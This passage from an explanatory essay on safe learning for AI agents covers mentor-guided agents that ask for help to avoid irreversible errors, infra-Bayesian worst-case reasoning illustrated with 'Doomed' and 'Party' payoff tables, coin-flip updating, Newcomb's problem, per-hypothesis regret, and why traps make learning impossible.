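- Each state is a point in a space with n dimensions, and what the mentor does in one state is nearly as good in a nearby state. For instance, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually call for the same response.
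- The agent can measure how far its current state is from the states in which it has asked before.
- The mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn.

The agent has a learner that predicts what the mentor would do. If the mentor has taken the predicted action in a similar enough state, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does. It also asks at random moments to train the learner. The agent never uses rewards, and the mentor doesn't have to be optimal.

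A low average rate of errors isn't enough here, since a single early error can cost nearly T steps of reward. The total chance of an irreversible error over the whole run has to shrink as T grows. Plaut and colleagues achieve this by requiring closer matches in longer runs. Apart from constants and logarithms, their bounds on the regret and on the number of requests for help both grow in proportion to

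$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

so the regret per step and the share of steps with a request both tend to 0. They do so very slowly if states have many dimensions. The table shows T^(−1/(2n+2)), the part of the bound that shrinks, for a run of a million steps.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a request for help |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

With 10 dimensions, the share would not fall to 10% until the run reached 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are weak when there are many dimensions and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that an initial set of recorded data could reduce the need for help. They also note that the agent must recognize unfamiliar states perfectly, which no current method can do.

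An earlier result by Vanessa Kosoy (2019) avoids the dependence on dimensions by assuming a finite number of states and hypotheses. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward even with a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

An unavoidable disaster cancels out, as it does under relative pessimism, and the result depends on the baseline, here the mentor. In both versions of the payoff table, Plaut and colleagues' agent learns to choose whatever the mentor chooses, even if that is Party.

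### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Cohen and Hutter assume that one of the agent's models is exactly right. A real agent can't count on that, because the world contains the agent and other things at least as complex. Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose models are all incomplete. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) proposes that such an agent look for properties of the world that it can learn and use, even if it can never learn them all.

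A hypothesis in this theory is a set of possible environments that share some property. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. It includes every way of producing the odd-numbered bits, even ways no computer could reproduce.

Filan asked why the agent couldn't average over all the environments in the set. Kosoy replied that an average also makes definite predictions about the odd bits. An agent can use only averages it can compute, so it would give probability 1 to the claim that the odd bits follow some computable pattern, which may be false.

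The agent therefore judges a policy by its worst result within each hypothesis, and then averages these worst results using the prior. If hypothesis i is the set H_i and has weight w_i, the agent chooses the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_i w_i \min_{M \in H_i} V(\pi, M)$$

This is ordinary maximization of the average payoff if every set contains a single environment, and the worst-case rule if there is only one hypothesis.

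### Where Doomed belongs

Suppose the agent has one hypothesis that contains only Ordinary, with a weight of 0.9, and another that contains only Doomed, with a weight of 0.1. In version 2 of the payoff table, Build scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 and Party scores 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so the agent picks Build. In version 1, Doomed adds nothing to any act's score, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

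The earlier failure recurs if every hypothesis allows for Doomed. The worst result within each hypothesis is then the one in Doomed, so Build scores 0 and Party scores 1. In general, the agent acts as if the probability of Doomed were the total weight of the hypotheses that allow for it.

| Weight of the hypotheses that contain Doomed | Build | Party | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 2.8 | Build |
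| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | Build |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.2 | Party |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Party |

The choice changes at a weight of 7/8, as it does for an agent that maximizes average payoff. So the prior fixes the worst-case rule if the designers treat doom as a separate hypothesis, but not if they add "unless disaster strikes" to every hypothesis. The second case is a real risk because hypotheses in this theory are meant to leave many things open.

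For a single decision, a weight of 0.1 on Doomed has the same effect as a contamination level of 0.1. They differ when Build takes time. In the contamination model, the risk recurs at every step, which reduced a payoff of 10 after 12 steps to about 2.8. A hypothesis's weight applies only once, to the whole future, so without discounting Build still scores 9.

The same approach helps in Abate and colleagues' two-state example, where all policies tie if the whole range of ξ is a single hypothesis. The designers could divide the range into three equally weighted hypotheses, with ξ between 0 and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and 0.3 and 0.5. Always taking a₂ would then score about 2.5, and always taking a₁ about 1.6. The extra reward of 0.001 for a₁, which reversed the choice under their tie-breaking method, would make almost no difference. But the scores depend on where the designers divide the range, and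 narrower hypotheses require them to know more about the world.

Diffractor and Vanessa call the force that picks the worst environment "Murphy". They note that the resulting worst-case values are only lower bounds, so an agent that faces no real adversary will do better than its guarantee. This addresses the objection that the agent's predictions are too pessimistic, but not the objection to its choices, because the agent still picks Party when every hypothesis contains Doomed.

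An agent that doesn't assign probabilities within a hypothesis might still assign them between hypotheses, as weights for how much priority to give to doing well under each one. Complicated hypotheses are harder to learn, so it makes sense to give them less weight. On this view, a weight of 0.1 on Doomed is partly the designers' decision and not just an estimate of the risk.

### Updating without creating new ties

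An agent that assumes the worst can't simply discard the scenarios that new evidence rules out. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with a coin flip. The agent sees how the coin landed, then says "heads" or "tails". Its hypothesis contains two environments, COPY and REVERSE HEADS. In COPY, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, the agent earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says.

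| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

An agent that cannot randomize should therefore plan to say "tails" every time. But suppose the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen. "Heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS, so the two answers tie and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

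To restore it, the agent must remember what its policy would have earned if the coin had landed tails. That possibility contributed 0.5 to the average in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With these amounts included, saying "heads" guarantees 0.25 and saying "tails" guarantees 0.5, as before. Infra-Bayesian updating keeps such a record for every environment. Beukman and colleagues' example of the 99% reliable signal involves a similar mistake.

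The theory can also exclude scenarios from the worst case by making them extremely good. Kosoy uses this for Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor guesses whether an agent will take one box or two. The first box contains a million dollars if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The second always contains $1,000. The hypothesis allows any prediction but attaches an infinite reward to a wrong one. The worst case is then always a correct prediction, so taking only the first box guarantees a million dollars and taking both guarantees $1,000. Lanier and colleagues' penalty C kept their adversary away from locked cabinets in the same way.

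### Regret for each hypothesis

Brittany Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend instead of their own introduction, adapts regret to this setting. The regret of a policy under a hypothesis H is the gap between the best worst case that any policy has in H and the worst case of the policy in question:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, H) = \max_{\pi'} \min_{M \in H} V(\pi', M) \;-\; \min_{M \in H} V(\pi, M)$$

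This differs from the regret in the earlier sections, which compares a policy with the best policy for each environment. The table shows the new measure in version 2.

| Hypothesis | Best worst case | Regret of Steady | Regret of Build | Regret of Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Doomed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary or Doomed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, Party has zero regret even though it gives up 7 points in Ordinary, because Doomed lowers the standard for the whole hypothesis.

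With weights of 0.9 on Ordinary and 0.1 on Doomed, the average regret is 0.1 for Build and 6.3 for Party. The difference of 6.2 equals the difference between Build's score of 9 and Party's score of 2.8. Minimizing average regret therefore always leads to the same choice as maximizing the average of the worst cases.

### Why traps block learning

Researchers use regret mainly to study whether an agent can learn. A collection of hypotheses is learnable if there are policies whose regret under every hypothesis tends to 0 as the discount factor γ approaches 1, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the less value an agent loses by experimenting. An agent that wastes the first 100 steps loses up to 63% of the total value when γ is 0.99, but only about 1% when γ is 0.9999.

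Patience does not help with a trap, a mistake that loses reward forever. Suppose that under one hypothesis the left door leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and the right door to nothing, and that under another the doors are swapped. As in the T-mazes, the agent can do no better than toss a coin, which leaves a regret of 1/2 under both hypotheses, whatever the discount factor. A prior of 60% on the left door would make the agent go left, but it still could not learn which door leads to the reward before its choice is final, so the regret is irreducible and keeps accumulating.

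The simplest way to exclude traps is to divide time into episodes and carry nothing over from one to the next, as when a simulator resets a robot after each fall. Outside a simulator, the agent needs advance information or a mentor who knows which actions are safe.

A disaster that strikes whatever the agent does is not a trap. If both doors lead to nothing under a separate hypothesis, every policy has zero regret under it, and it doesn't stop the agent from learning the others. But if one hypothesis allows either door to be the bad one, an agent that cannot randomize has a worst case of 0 whichever door it chooses. Its regret is then also 0, so the hypothesis counts as learnable, even though the agent may walk through the wrong door and earn nothing forever.
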